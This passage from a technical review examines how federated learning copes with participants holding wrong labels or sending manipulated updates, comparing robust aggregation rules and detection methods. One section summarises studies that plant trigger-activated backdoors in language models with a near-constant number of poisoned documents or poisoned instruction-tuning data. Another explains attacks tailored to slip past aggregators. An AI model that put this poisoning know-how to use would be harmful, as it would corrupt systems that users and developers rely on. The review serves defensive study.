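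The error bound for this method depends on $\epsilon$, the larger of two fractions: the bad participants' share of all participants and their share of all examples. Zhao, Yu and Wan note that both must be small for training to converge. The formula for the threshold helps to explain why, since it limits the pull of a bad participant with $n_i$ examples to $n_iT_0+M\sqrt{n_i}$. Added up over all bad participants, the first term depends only on their total number of examples, but the second also depends on how those examples are divided. One participant with 10,000 examples contributes $100M$ to the second term, while 100 participants with 100 examples each together contribute $1{,}000M$. Using only the share of examples would therefore underestimate the effect of many small bad participants, and one very large one would be underestimated if only the share of participants were used.

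If participants draw their data from the same distribution and $\epsilon$ is small, the part of the bound caused by bad participants is of order

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{N/m}},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $N/m$ is the average number of examples per participant. Four times as much data per participant halves this bound, because honest gradients then lie closer together and the thresholds can be tighter. The floor for plain averaging, $\delta A$, contains no such factor. But if the participants' data differ, the bound has another part, proportional to $\epsilon$ and to the size of the differences, which larger datasets do not reduce.

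Zhao, Yu and Wan find that, for small $\epsilon$, unequal dataset sizes do not worsen the order of the bound, which they call somewhat surprising. Unequal sizes matter more as $\epsilon$ approaches one half. At $\epsilon=0.4$, the bound contains a factor of 5 for datasets of unequal size and about 2.2 for datasets of equal size.

In a test on MNIST with 500 participants, a fifth of whom sent manipulated gradients, the method was almost as accurate with randomly varying dataset sizes as with equal ones. The other aggregators did somewhat worse when sizes varied. Participants sent one gradient per round, so the thresholds might need adjusting if participants trained for several local epochs.

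The method also works less well when honest participants have very different data. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that Huber aggregators can give biased results and fail when heterogeneity is high and a substantial fraction of participants are bad. A threshold based on dataset size allows for random variation in a small sample, but not for a hospital whose patients really are unusual.

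### When excluding bad data costs more than it saves

Defences that discard outliers also lose information. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values of each parameter, so a server that guards against 40% bad participants by cutting 40% from each end uses only the middle fifth of the values. Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends on the quality and amount of data.

Suppose that $n$ samples serve to estimate a mean. A share $q$ of them come from a bad source that shifts every value by $b$, and every sample has variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging everything gives a bias of $qb$ and a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Excluding the bad source removes the bias but leaves only $(1-q)n$ samples. The mean squared errors are

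$$\text{keep: } q^2b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \text{exclude: } \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-q)n}.$$

Exclusion has the lower error only when

$$n>\frac{\sigma^2}{q(1-q)b^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $q=0.2$ and $b=0.2$, the break-even point is about 156 samples.

| Samples in total | Error if kept | Error if excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0216 | 0.0250 |
| 156 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.00125 |
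| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.000125 |

The bad source is worth keeping with 50 samples, but with 10,000, keeping it makes the error almost 14 times as large because more samples don't reduce the bias of 0.04.

The difference between the average of the bad samples and the average of the good ones has a variance of $\sigma^2/(q(1-q)n)$. At the break-even point, the shift $b$ equals one standard error of that difference, and exclusion helps only when $b$ is larger. A shift of one standard error is hard to distinguish from chance. A common standard of evidence is two standard errors, which would take about 625 samples here. In this simple case, a source that is clearly bad by that standard is also worth excluding. Excluding sources on weak evidence can do more harm than good, and this mistake is most likely when datasets are small.

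Reducing a bad source's weight can give a lower error than either keeping it at full weight or excluding it. At the break-even point, where those two choices give the same error, halving the weight gives an error of 0.0072, which is 10% lower. This supports methods that gradually reduce a suspicious participant's weight, although finding the best weight requires an estimate of $b$.

Without a server, participants can reasonably make different decisions about the same neighbour. Suppose the neighbour has 40 samples with a shift of 0.2. Including those samples cuts the squared error of a participant with only ten good samples from 0.1 to 0.046. A participant with 1,000 good samples does slightly better without them. Real training is more complicated, because models pass through many neighbours over many rounds and wrong labels do not shift every example equally. Excluding a participant may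 also remove the only examples of a class.

### Share or absolute number?

In the calculation above, the bias is $qb$, so the harm depends on the share of bad data, and adding good data reduces it. An experiment with non-federated language models appears to contradict this.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The training data grew with model size, from 6 billion tokens (word fragments) to 260 billion. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

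The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor during fine-tuning, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In both kinds of training, the models behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

This result may not apply to general accuracy. As in the backdoor experiments on placement, almost no clean example contains the trigger, so close to 100% of the examples that contain it are poisoned, however much clean text we add. Adding correctly labelled 3s, by contrast, lowers the share of wrong labels among images of 3s. The share of bad examples therefore matters in both cases, if we measure it among similar inputs rather than across the whole dataset.

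A variant of the earlier ten-participant example shows how this could work in federated training. One bad participant still pulls the model towards $x=10$, but the nine good participants' data now contain no information about $x$, so their gradients are zero. The model therefore converges to 10 instead of 1. With a step size of 0.1, it covers 99% of the distance in about 460 rounds. With 99 good participants instead of nine, it still converges to 10, but covering 99% of the distance takes about 4,600 rounds.

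The bad participants' share may therefore determine how fast the model learns a hidden trigger, rather than whether it eventually learns it. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, more clean text also meant more training steps, and the model still processed every poisoned document. If clean participants join a federation that runs for a fixed number of rounds, the poisoned examples have less total effect, so the near-constant number of poisoned documents might not carry over, even for triggers. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work finding that poisoning with wrong labels can be largely ineffective in federated training because averaging dilutes it.

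*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) compared flipped labels and hidden triggers in the same federation. Ten participants with heterogeneous data trained the final layer of a model that could already recognise simple sketches. In the first test, the bad participants labelled all their circles as donuts. The table shows the results after 50 rounds with a server.

| Bad participants | Their share of the weight | Share of circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
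|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

The share of circles with the wrong label predicted the damage, but the number of bad participants and their total weight did not. Five bad participants with half the total weight did no measurable harm, while three with a third of the weight did, because those three happened to hold most of the circles. These are single runs, and the model started from clean training, which may explain why relabelling 64% of the circles caused it to misclassify so few. The error was also still growing when training stopped.

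In the second test, the bad participants added a small pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts. Here the damage increased steadily with the amount of bad data. When 2%, 6.8%, 10% and 20% of all training sketches carried the pattern, the model classified 0.7%, 21.9%, 31.3% and 54.7% of marked test sketches as donuts, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. The three bad participants used similar amounts of bad data in both tests (888 relabelled circles and 843 marked sketches), but the marked sketches had no correctly labelled counterparts to counteract their effect.

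Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) found in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* that how poisoned examples are distributed matters as well as their share. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models with ten honest participants, some of which had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. When 2% of every participant's data was poisoned, the backdoor trigger worked more than 70% of the time, rising to about 95% when 6% or more was poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

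The researchers then poisoned 10% of the data of only some participants. With one affected participant out of ten, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time, and with four it worked just over 60% of the time. If the datasets were equally large, 4% of all the data was poisoned when four participants were affected, yet the trigger worked less often than when 2% of every participant's data was poisoned. Spreading the bad data across all participants did more harm than concentrating it in a few, as it did with the altered 9s in Sabella and colleagues' experiment.

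## Do robust ways of combining models beat plain averaging?

Robust aggregators are usually much safer than plain averaging when a participant can send any message. When bad participants follow the training procedure but have wrong labels, the better choice depends on how much the good participants' data differ. Robust aggregators match or slightly beat plain averaging when the data are similar, but when each participant holds different classes, they can discard so much useful information that plain averaging is more accurate.

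### How the rules work

Suppose a participant combines five models, each consisting of a single number, and one of them is bad. The ideal result is the average of the four good models. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean discards an equal number of the highest and lowest values (here one of each) and averages the rest.

| Good models | Bad model | Average of the good models | Mean of all five | Median | Trimmed mean |
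|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 103 | 3 | 23 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1,000,003 | 3 | 200,003 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 12 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, increasing the bad value moves the plain mean further, with no limit on how far it can move, but doesn't change the median or trimmed mean. In the third row, the bad value is moderate and one good participant differs from the others, perhaps because only it has images of a certain digit. The median and trimmed mean leave out that participant's value of 12 as an outlier, so the plain mean is closer to the right answer.

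According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for training with a server, Krum was the first rule proven to resist Byzantine participants. It selects one participant's model and ignores the rest. If up to $f$ of the $n$ models may be bad, Krum adds up the squared distances from each model to the $n-f-2$ models closest to it, and picks the model with the lowest total. In the first row of the table, $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each total uses the two closest numbers. The total is $1^2+1^2=2$ for the number 2 and $3^2+4^2=25$ for the number 6. Krum returns 2, which is safe from the outlier but reflects only what one participant has learned.

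Centred clipping limits how far each model can pull the result. It starts from a reference point $v$, such as the result of the previous round, and computes

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is participant $i$'s model and $\tau$ is a chosen limit. A model further than $\tau$ from the reference counts as if it were exactly $\tau$ away in the same direction. With $v=3$ and $\tau=4$, the first row gives 3.8, and so does the second. One bad participant can move the result by at most $\tau/n$ per step, which is 0.8 here.

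Researchers designed these rules for a server that sees every model. In a network, each participant has to apply them to its own few neighbours. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose a rule for this situation, BALANCE, in which each participant uses its own model as the reference. In round $t$ of $T$, participant $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model only if

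$$\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert\le\gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\lVert w_i\rVert .$$

With the paper's settings, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, the permitted distance falls from 30% to 11% of the length of the participant's own model, because good models should become more alike as training converges. The participant then gives half the weight to its own model and half to the average of the models it accepted.

BALANCE can be used without knowing how many neighbours are bad. Its convergence proof assumes IID data and that the good participants would stay connected to one another if the bad ones were removed. The rule can still fail when bad participants occupy certain positions in the network, as the earlier placement experiments showed.

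### What a false message can do

A Byzantine participant that knows the other models can set a plain average to any value. In the first row of the table, the good models add up to 12. To make the average of all five equal 50, the bad participant sends $5\times50-12=238$. In a network, it can do this to each neighbour separately, and the neighbours pass the result on.

Fang and colleagues tested several rules with 20 participants, four of them malicious, in a network where everyone had ten neighbours. The task was MNIST, and about 80% of each participant's images were of one digit. The table gives the highest error rate among the non-malicious participants, in per cent.

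| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Data attack on the inputs | Random messages | Attack tailored to the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| Krum | 10 | 12 | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 12 | 49 | 11 | 81 |
| Median | 14 | 14 | 45 | 15 | 63 |

Random messages reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of guessing but had almost no effect on the three robust rules. Flipped labels did not measurably harm plain averaging, even when a fifth of the participants were bad and the data was fairly heterogeneous. An attacker who knows the rule can defeat it, as the last column shows.

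Robust rules also gave uneven protection in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On MNIST, averaged over eight kinds of manipulated message and several training settings, the median reached 72.5% accuracy and centred clipping 66.8%, compared with 62.4% for plain averaging. The trimmed mean (59.1%) and Krum (58.4%) did worse. On CIFAR-10, all four robust rules beat plain averaging (57.2%), and the median was again the most accurate at 68.8%.

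The stronger attacks exploit the differences between good participants. In "A Little Is Enough", the attackers measure the average and standard deviation of the good updates for each parameter, then shift their own values from the average by a small multiple of the standard deviation so that they do not look like outliers. The more the good participants' data differ, the further the attackers can shift the result without being noticed.

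### Why wrong labels do bounded harm

When a fraction $\delta$ of the participants train honestly on wrong labels, and their gradients stay within a distance $A$ of the good participants' average, plain averaging has an error floor of order $\delta^2A^2$.

Robust aggregators have an error floor too, and it depends on how much the good participants differ. Peng and colleagues describe a robust aggregator by a constant $\rho$, which limits its error to $\rho$ times the largest distance between a good participant's update and the average of the good updates. With a server, the floor is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest distance between a good participant's gradient and the average of the good gradients. They prove that no rule can have a $\rho$ below the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1, and that no such rule exists once half the participants are bad.

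The comparison therefore depends on $A$ and $\xi$. With IID data, the good participants have similar gradients, so $\xi$ is small and a robust aggregator can have the lower floor. If each participant holds data from a different class, $\xi$ grows to about the same order as $A$. For softmax regression with nine good participants and ten classes, Peng and colleagues' bounds still allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$ if inputs have similar lengths. In their experiments, however, $A$ and $\xi$ were close.

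When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the upper bounds favour plain averaging, whose squared error is at most of order $\delta^2\xi^2$. The bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean, $1/\delta$ for centred clipping, and $1/(1-3\delta)^2$ for FABA, which repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average of those that remain. The bounds omit constants, so the table does too.

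| Share of bad participants | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FABA | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 30% | 1 | 6.3 | 100 | 3.3 |

Peng and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a squared error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ unless the bad participants have been identified. A version of the earlier ten-participant example shows why. Suppose nine participants send 0 and one sends 10. If the one that sent 10 is bad, the right answer is 0. If it is a good participant with unusual patients, and one of the other nine has bad data that happen to look normal, the right answer is the average of eight 0s and a 10, which is about 1.11. A rule receives the same ten values in both cases, so it can't give the right answer in both.

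Any rule that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result in both cases, so its error is at least 0.56 in one of them. The median, 0, is exactly right in the first case and off by 1.11 in the second. The mean, 1, is off by 1 in the first case and by 0.11 in the second. Following the majority therefore relies on unusual participants being bad, which becomes less likely as good participants differ more from one another.

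### Global and local contamination

A robust aggregator on a server compares each update with all the others, but in a decentralised network it compares only the models in one neighbourhood, where the share of bad models may be much higher. Plain averaging with doubly stochastic weights, which Peng and colleagues call the weighted mean, gives every participant equal influence, so its error floor depends on the global contamination rate, $\delta$, and not on the shape of the network.

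The relevant measure for robust aggregators is the local contamination rate, $\delta_{\max}$. Peng and colleagues analyse rules that return exactly the good model when all the good models in a neighbourhood are identical and outnumber the bad ones. The trimmed mean, FABA and IOS (a version of FABA that uses the network's mixing weights) all do this. Centred clipping does not, because a clipped bad model still shifts the result slightly.

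With strongly heterogeneous data, so that $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the squared errors are of order

$$\delta^2\xi^2\ \text{ for the weighted mean},\qquad \delta_{\max}^2\xi^2\ \text{ for the best majority-following rule}.$$

Peng and colleagues apply this to networks of ten participants, one of them bad. In the fan network, the nine good participants form a line and the bad one is linked to all of them. A good participant at the end of the line combines its own model, its neighbour's and the bad participant's, so the local rate is 1/3. The global rate is 1/10, so the squared errors differ by a factor of about 11, ignoring constants. In the "two-castle" network, every good participant linked to the bad one combines at least nine models, so the local rate is 1/9 and the factor is only about 1.2.

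The averaging weights help to explain the difference. In the fan, the bad participant has nine links, so the Metropolis–Hastings weights give its model exactly a tenth of every good participant's average. A trimmed mean that allows for one bad model drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter. The participant at the end of the line has only three models to combine, so it keeps just the middle value. If its neighbour on the line has learned something the other two models lack, such as how to recognise a particular digit, the trimmed mean tends to remove it.

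A bad participant that follows the protocol also passes on what it has learned from its neighbours. If the good participants are connected only through the bad one, a robust aggregator that rejects its model also cuts them off from one another. The weighted mean keeps them connected, but they also learn from some wrong labels.

The factor of 11 is not guaranteed, because the upper bound for robust aggregators holds only if the good participants are well connected among themselves. None of the rules that Peng and colleagues analyse meets this condition on the fan. For FABA and IOS, the constant $\rho$ is of order $\delta_{\max}/(1-3\delta_{\max})$, which has no finite value at a local rate of 1/3.

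The constants in the proofs are also too loose to show that the weighted mean does better on networks like the fan. Its squared error floor is at most $4\delta^2A^2$, while the worst case constructed for the majority-following rules has an error of at least $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2/8$ when $A=\xi$. The weighted mean's bound is lower only if the local rate is more than 5.7 times the global rate, and on the fan it is 3.3 times. The constructed network also links all the good participants to one another, so every good neighbourhood contains all of them and the local rate cannot exceed the global rate. The evidence for the weighted mean on such networks as the fan is therefore mainly experimental.

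### Tests on three networks

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST and ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-100. One of the ten participants had reversed its labels. They used the two-castle and fan networks, as well as a line in which the bad participant separated the good ones into two groups. In the mildly heterogeneous split, the mix of classes varied randomly between participants. In the strongly heterogeneous split, each participant had its own classes, either one MNIST digit or ten CIFAR-100 classes.

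| Network | Local rate | IID | Mildly heterogeneous | Strongly heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | 1/9 | All rules close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Weighted mean among the best |
| Line | At least 1/3 | All rules close to training without an attack | All rules lose accuracy | Weighted mean best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS fall sharply |
| Fan | 1/3 | Robust rules such as IOS ahead | Robust rules start to lose accuracy | Weighted mean best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS fall sharply |

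The weighted mean did best where the data were most heterogeneous and the local rate was highest, which fits the theory's main prediction. But its advantage is narrow. It never clearly won with IID data, and it lost to FABA and IOS with mildly heterogeneous data on the two-castle network.

Ten participants is a small federation, but Peng and colleagues ran some larger tests on the two-castle network with Tiny-ImageNet, a more varied set of photographs. The weighted mean did worse than the robust rules with IID and mildly heterogeneous data. With strongly heterogeneous data it came second, slightly behind a rule based on the geometric median. It stayed in the top three when two or three of the ten participants were bad, and when one of 20 or 30 was bad. These tests don't show what happens with hundreds of participants.

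The strongly heterogeneous tests may also favour the weighted mean because of how they divide the data, which has little to do with the network. In the MNIST version, only the bad participant has images of its digit, and all of them carry the wrong label, so excluding its model cannot help the other models learn to recognise that digit. Robust aggregation therefore gains little from excluding the bad participant, but it can still discard what the good participants' models have learned about the other nine digits. If good participants also had correctly labelled images of the digit, excluding the bad participant could restore the lost accuracy.

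### The cost when nobody is bad

Peng and colleagues' earlier experiments with a server support this explanation and also measure how much accuracy is lost when a defence is used unnecessarily. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten participants, one of which flipped a chosen share of its labels. Lower values of the parameter $\beta$ meant that the digits were divided less evenly among participants. LFighter is a defence that groups similar updates and discards the group it classifies as poisoned. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

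| Split | Labels flipped by one participant | Plain averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly IID ($\beta=5$) | 0% | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Nearly IID ($\beta=5$) | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Heterogeneous ($\beta=0.1$) | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Heterogeneous ($\beta=0.1$) | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
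| Very heterogeneous ($\beta=0.01$) | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Very heterogeneous ($\beta=0.01$) | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With no bad participants and nearly IID data, the robust rules lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with plain averaging. When the data were very heterogeneous, the trimmed mean lowered it by more than 14 points, FABA and LFighter by nearly 8, and centred clipping by about 3. The trimmed mean did worse with ten good participants than plain averaging did when one participant had flipped all its labels.

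In the very heterogeneous split, label flipping lowered plain averaging's accuracy by about 9.5 points, roughly what a model would lose by misreading one of the ten digits. In the intermediate split, FABA and LFighter beat plain averaging by about 11 points and were as accurate as clean training. More participants probably had correctly labelled images of the affected digits in that split, so excluding the bad participant did little harm to accuracy. LFighter also beat plain averaging by 11 points at $\beta=0.03$ when all the labels were flipped, so strong heterogeneity alone does not make plain averaging the best choice.

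In the intermediate split, FABA was also more accurate when the bad participant flipped more of its labels, reaching 90.0% accuracy with 60% flipped and 94.3% with 80% flipped. This is presumably because FABA could then tell the bad participant from the good ones. With fewer wrong labels, FABA may have removed a good participant with unusual data.

The trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping can give good participants unequal influence when some have more neighbours than others, as neighbourhood averaging did in the earlier example of three participants in a line. Peng and colleagues' upper bound therefore contains an extra term that grows with the heterogeneity and with this inequality, even when every participant is good. IOS and clipped gossip, the network version of centred clipping, avoid this term because they use doubly stochastic weights.

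Fang and colleagues also found that, even without an attack, existing robust rules produced high error rates when each participant treated its own model as just one more input. They therefore gave each participant's own model half the weight in their tests, which probably made the robust rules look more accurate than they would be in their basic form.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the accuracy lost by using a robust rule varied greatly between rules. With heterogeneous MNIST data and one gradient step per round, plain averaging had an average accuracy of 94.7% under seven attacks based on poisoned data. The trimmed mean had 93.2%, while Krum and the median had about 75%. Because these results were measured under attack, and five of the seven attacks also manipulated training or the updates, the differences only roughly indicate how much accuracy is lost through the rules themselves.

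### Misjudging the number of bad participants

The trimmed mean, Krum, FABA and IOS all need an estimate of how many models are bad. If the estimate is too low, the protection can disappear. Suppose a participant receives 1, 2, 3 and 6 from good participants and 103 from each of two bad ones. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end averages 2, 3, 6 and 103, which gives 28.5, and the attackers can again move this result without limit. Removing two values from each end leaves 3 and 6, which average 4.5.

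If the estimate is too high, the rule discards good models. The rows for 0% flipped labels in the previous table show this effect, since the robust rules allowed for a bad participant when there was none. A small neighbourhood may also have too few models to discard. A participant at the end of a line has only its own model and one other, so removing the highest and lowest values would leave nothing.

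A single estimate of the share of bad participants in the whole network is not enough to decide how many models each participant should remove, because bad participants are unevenly distributed. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants are bad and that all 100 form a ring in random order. On average, about 17 of the 90 good participants have at least one bad neighbour, and nearly one has two. Those 17 should remove one or two models, while the other good participants should remove none. Only 10% of the network is bad, but a good participant with one bad neighbour is combining three models, including its own, of which a third are bad. If both neighbours are bad, most of the models are bad, and following the majority means following them.

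Fang and colleagues criticise earlier network defences for assuming that each participant knows what share of its neighbours is malicious. BALANCE and centred clipping use a limit on distance instead, but this can also be misjudged. A limit wide enough to admit a good participant with unusual data also admits a bad one at the same distance.

### Choosing a rule without knowing the threat

The argument for plain averaging assumes that the harm is bounded, which an operator may be unable to check. Even a participant that only corrupts its data can break this assumption. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the attack on the inputs raised plain averaging's error to 90%, while flipping labels had no effect. This is probably because a gradient grows with the size of the inputs, so a participant that can enlarge its inputs can also enlarge $A$. Peng and colleagues' bound applies to participants whose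 labels are wrong but whose inputs are normal.

A targeted attack can also succeed even when the harm to overall accuracy is limited. Averaged over all the MNIST settings in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy under data-based attacks was nearly the same for plain averaging (89.6%), Krum (88.4%) and the median (90.1%). The attackers achieved their specific goal, such as making a trigger work, 77% of the time under plain averaging, 42% under the median and 29% under Krum.

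Centred clipping may be a compromise. It limits the influence of any single message, and in the very heterogeneous server tests it stayed within about three points of plain averaging, whether or not labels were flipped. But when messages were manipulated, its advantage over plain averaging was less than five points in each of Zhang and colleagues' two averages, so it may not protect well against a capable attacker.

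The decision also depends on how likely a Byzantine attack is. In Fang and colleagues' network, the trimmed mean had an error of 12% with flipped labels, compared with 10% for plain averaging. With random messages, a Byzantine attack, the errors were 11% and 90%. If these were the only two possibilities, the trimmed mean would have the lower expected error once the chance of random messages exceeded about 2.5%.

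That protection reduces accuracy more when data are very heterogeneous. In Peng and colleagues' server tests at $\beta=0.01$, the trimmed mean was about 12.5 points less accurate than plain averaging when one participant had flipped all its labels. If a Byzantine attack would reduce plain averaging's accuracy to that of guessing (10%) and leave the trimmed mean's at 72.6%, the trimmed mean would be the better choice only if the chance of such an attack were above about 17%. An attack tailored to the trimmed mean would raise that threshold.

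## Can bad participants be found without seeing their data?

A server can often pick out participants with bad data by examining their models or a few summary numbers, and in one set of tests it sorted all 20 participants correctly. However, these methods detect unusual behaviour, so a hospital with rare but correctly diagnosed patients can look the same as one with many wrong labels. Detection is harder without a server, because each participant can compare only its neighbours' models.

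### Losses and predictions

A model that has learned the common patterns has a high loss on wrongly labelled images, so a high average loss on a participant's data is a warning sign. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calculates this average separately for each class, because hospitals see different mixes of diseases. All participants first train together for 10 or 20 rounds. Each one then runs the shared model on its own data and sends the server one average loss per class. The server rescales the losses for each class to run from 0 to 1, then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the participants as two overlapping groups. It flags the group with the higher losses, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold.

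*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) looks for participants with wrong labels by measuring how their models' predictions spread out. After training on clean data, a model gives most images of a 3 a probability close to 100% for "3", so its predictions form one tight cluster per class. After training on wrong labels, the predictions spread out in more directions. Each participant measures this spread by how quickly the number of predictions around a given one grows with distance. If doubling the distance doubles the number, the predictions lie along a line and have dimension 1, and if it quadruples the number, they lie on a surface and have dimension 2. The participant sends the server only the average dimension.

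The server adds up each participant's scores over several passes and splits the totals into two groups, again with a Gaussian mixture model. Totals separate the groups better than the latest scores, which overlap more as training continues. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with noisy labels could pass as clean if it joins late, because its total would be low.

Wu and colleagues compared several signals on brain scans held by 20 participants, six of which had 30–50% wrong labels. The table gives averages over 10,000 runs of the clustering with different random seeds.

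| Signal | Noisy participants flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Average loss | 94.6% | 57.1% |
| Dimension of predictions, as in FedCorr | 100% | 54.5% |
| Loss per class, as in FedNoRo | 99.7% | 98.8% |

Using FedCorr's signal, the server flagged all six noisy participants, but it also flagged five of the 14 clean ones, so 54.5% of its flags (six of 11) were correct.

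With eight noisy participants, FedNoRo flagged 90.2% of them on average and no clean ones. It apparently identified the exact set in 88.8% of runs, which implies that it caught only about one of the eight on average in the rest. The losses were the same in every run, so the difference came from the random start of the clustering.

In Xu and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, about 60 of 100 participants had noise levels of at least 50%. FedCorr reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for FedAvg. Detection explains only part of this gain, because FedCorr also trains one participant at a time in its first stage. Without that schedule, its accuracy fell to 78.0%.

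Both methods divide participants into two groups, but real noise rates may vary continuously. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, noise rates rose evenly across participants. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise of up to 40%, FedNoRo's F1 score was almost nine points above FedAvg's in one heterogeneous data split and three points below it in another. The benchmark shares authors with FedNoRo, so it is not a fully independent test.

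### Gradients and activations

Label flipping leaves a clear trace in the output layer. Suppose the shared model sees an image of a 3 and assigns a probability of 90% to "3" and 5% to "8". The gradient for each score is $p-y$, so a correct label produces gradients of −0.10 for "3" and 0.05 for "8". If a participant has labelled the image 8, the gradients are 0.90 and −0.95, which are much larger in magnitude and have the opposite signs.

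LFighter, the clustering defence in Peng and colleagues' server tests, uses this contrast. It comes from *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022). The server clusters the gradients attached to the two affected classes, so participants send nothing beyond their usual updates. The paper recommends different clustering strategies for different data distributions, but LFighter still lost accuracy in those server tests when the data were very heterogeneous. Random label errors should also be harder to detect this way, because they don't all push the same two scores.

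Faulty inputs require a different signal. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (Li, Funk and colleagues, 2024) proposes FedNS, which separates clean participants from noisy ones in the first round. Each participant measures the size of its last-layer gradients on small batches of data and sends the server a summary. The server divides the summaries into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method, and treats the group with the higher average as clean. The method does not need most participants to be good, because it relies on the researchers' earlier observation that clean images gave higher values.

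In the FedNS tests, 15 of the 20 participants had only badly blurred or low-contrast images, so flagging everyone would have been right for 75% of participants. With batches of 16 or 32 images, FedNS classified every participant correctly on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. With one image per batch, it classified 85% of participants correctly on CIFAR-10 and 75% on PathMNIST.

FedNS gives flagged participants less weight instead of excluding them. With FedNova as the averaging rule, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 88.7%, while excluding them raised it to only 82.8%.

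Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, test how each model reacts to meaningless inputs. In every round, the server feeds 100 random inputs to each participant's model and records the activations, the numbers that each layer produces. It also records the shared model's activations and uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs a participant's activations poorly if they differ from the shared model's. The server leaves a model out of the round if its reconstruction error is above

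$$\tau=\mu+2\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all participants' errors.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA with 50 participants, of whom 2% to 20% were malicious. It ranked first overall against each kind of data poisoning on all three image datasets. However, its lead over one other method against backdoors, and over a different one against label flipping, was not statistically significant.

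The threshold limits how many participants FedNIA can catch. If ten of the 50 participants have an error of 1 and the other 40 have an error of 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, is then exactly 1, and nobody exceeds it. In any set of numbers, fewer than a fifth can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so with ten malicious participants, at least one must go undetected in every round, however much their errors stand out. With five in the same example, the threshold would be 0.7 and the server would catch them all. Hallaji and colleagues still found fairly stable accuracy when 20% of participants were malicious, presumably because removing most of the bad models was enough.

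LFighter and FedNIA need only the models that participants already send. FedNoRo, FedCorr and FedNS depend on numbers that participants calculate from their own data. Trusting these numbers is reasonable when the bad data are accidental, but an attacker could report false ones.

### Judging neighbours without a server

A participant with three neighbours has only four models to compare, including its own. That is too few to fit a mixture model reliably, and most of the neighbours may be bad. Two serverless methods therefore compare neighbours with the participant's own model or gradient, so the comparison does not depend on most neighbours being good.

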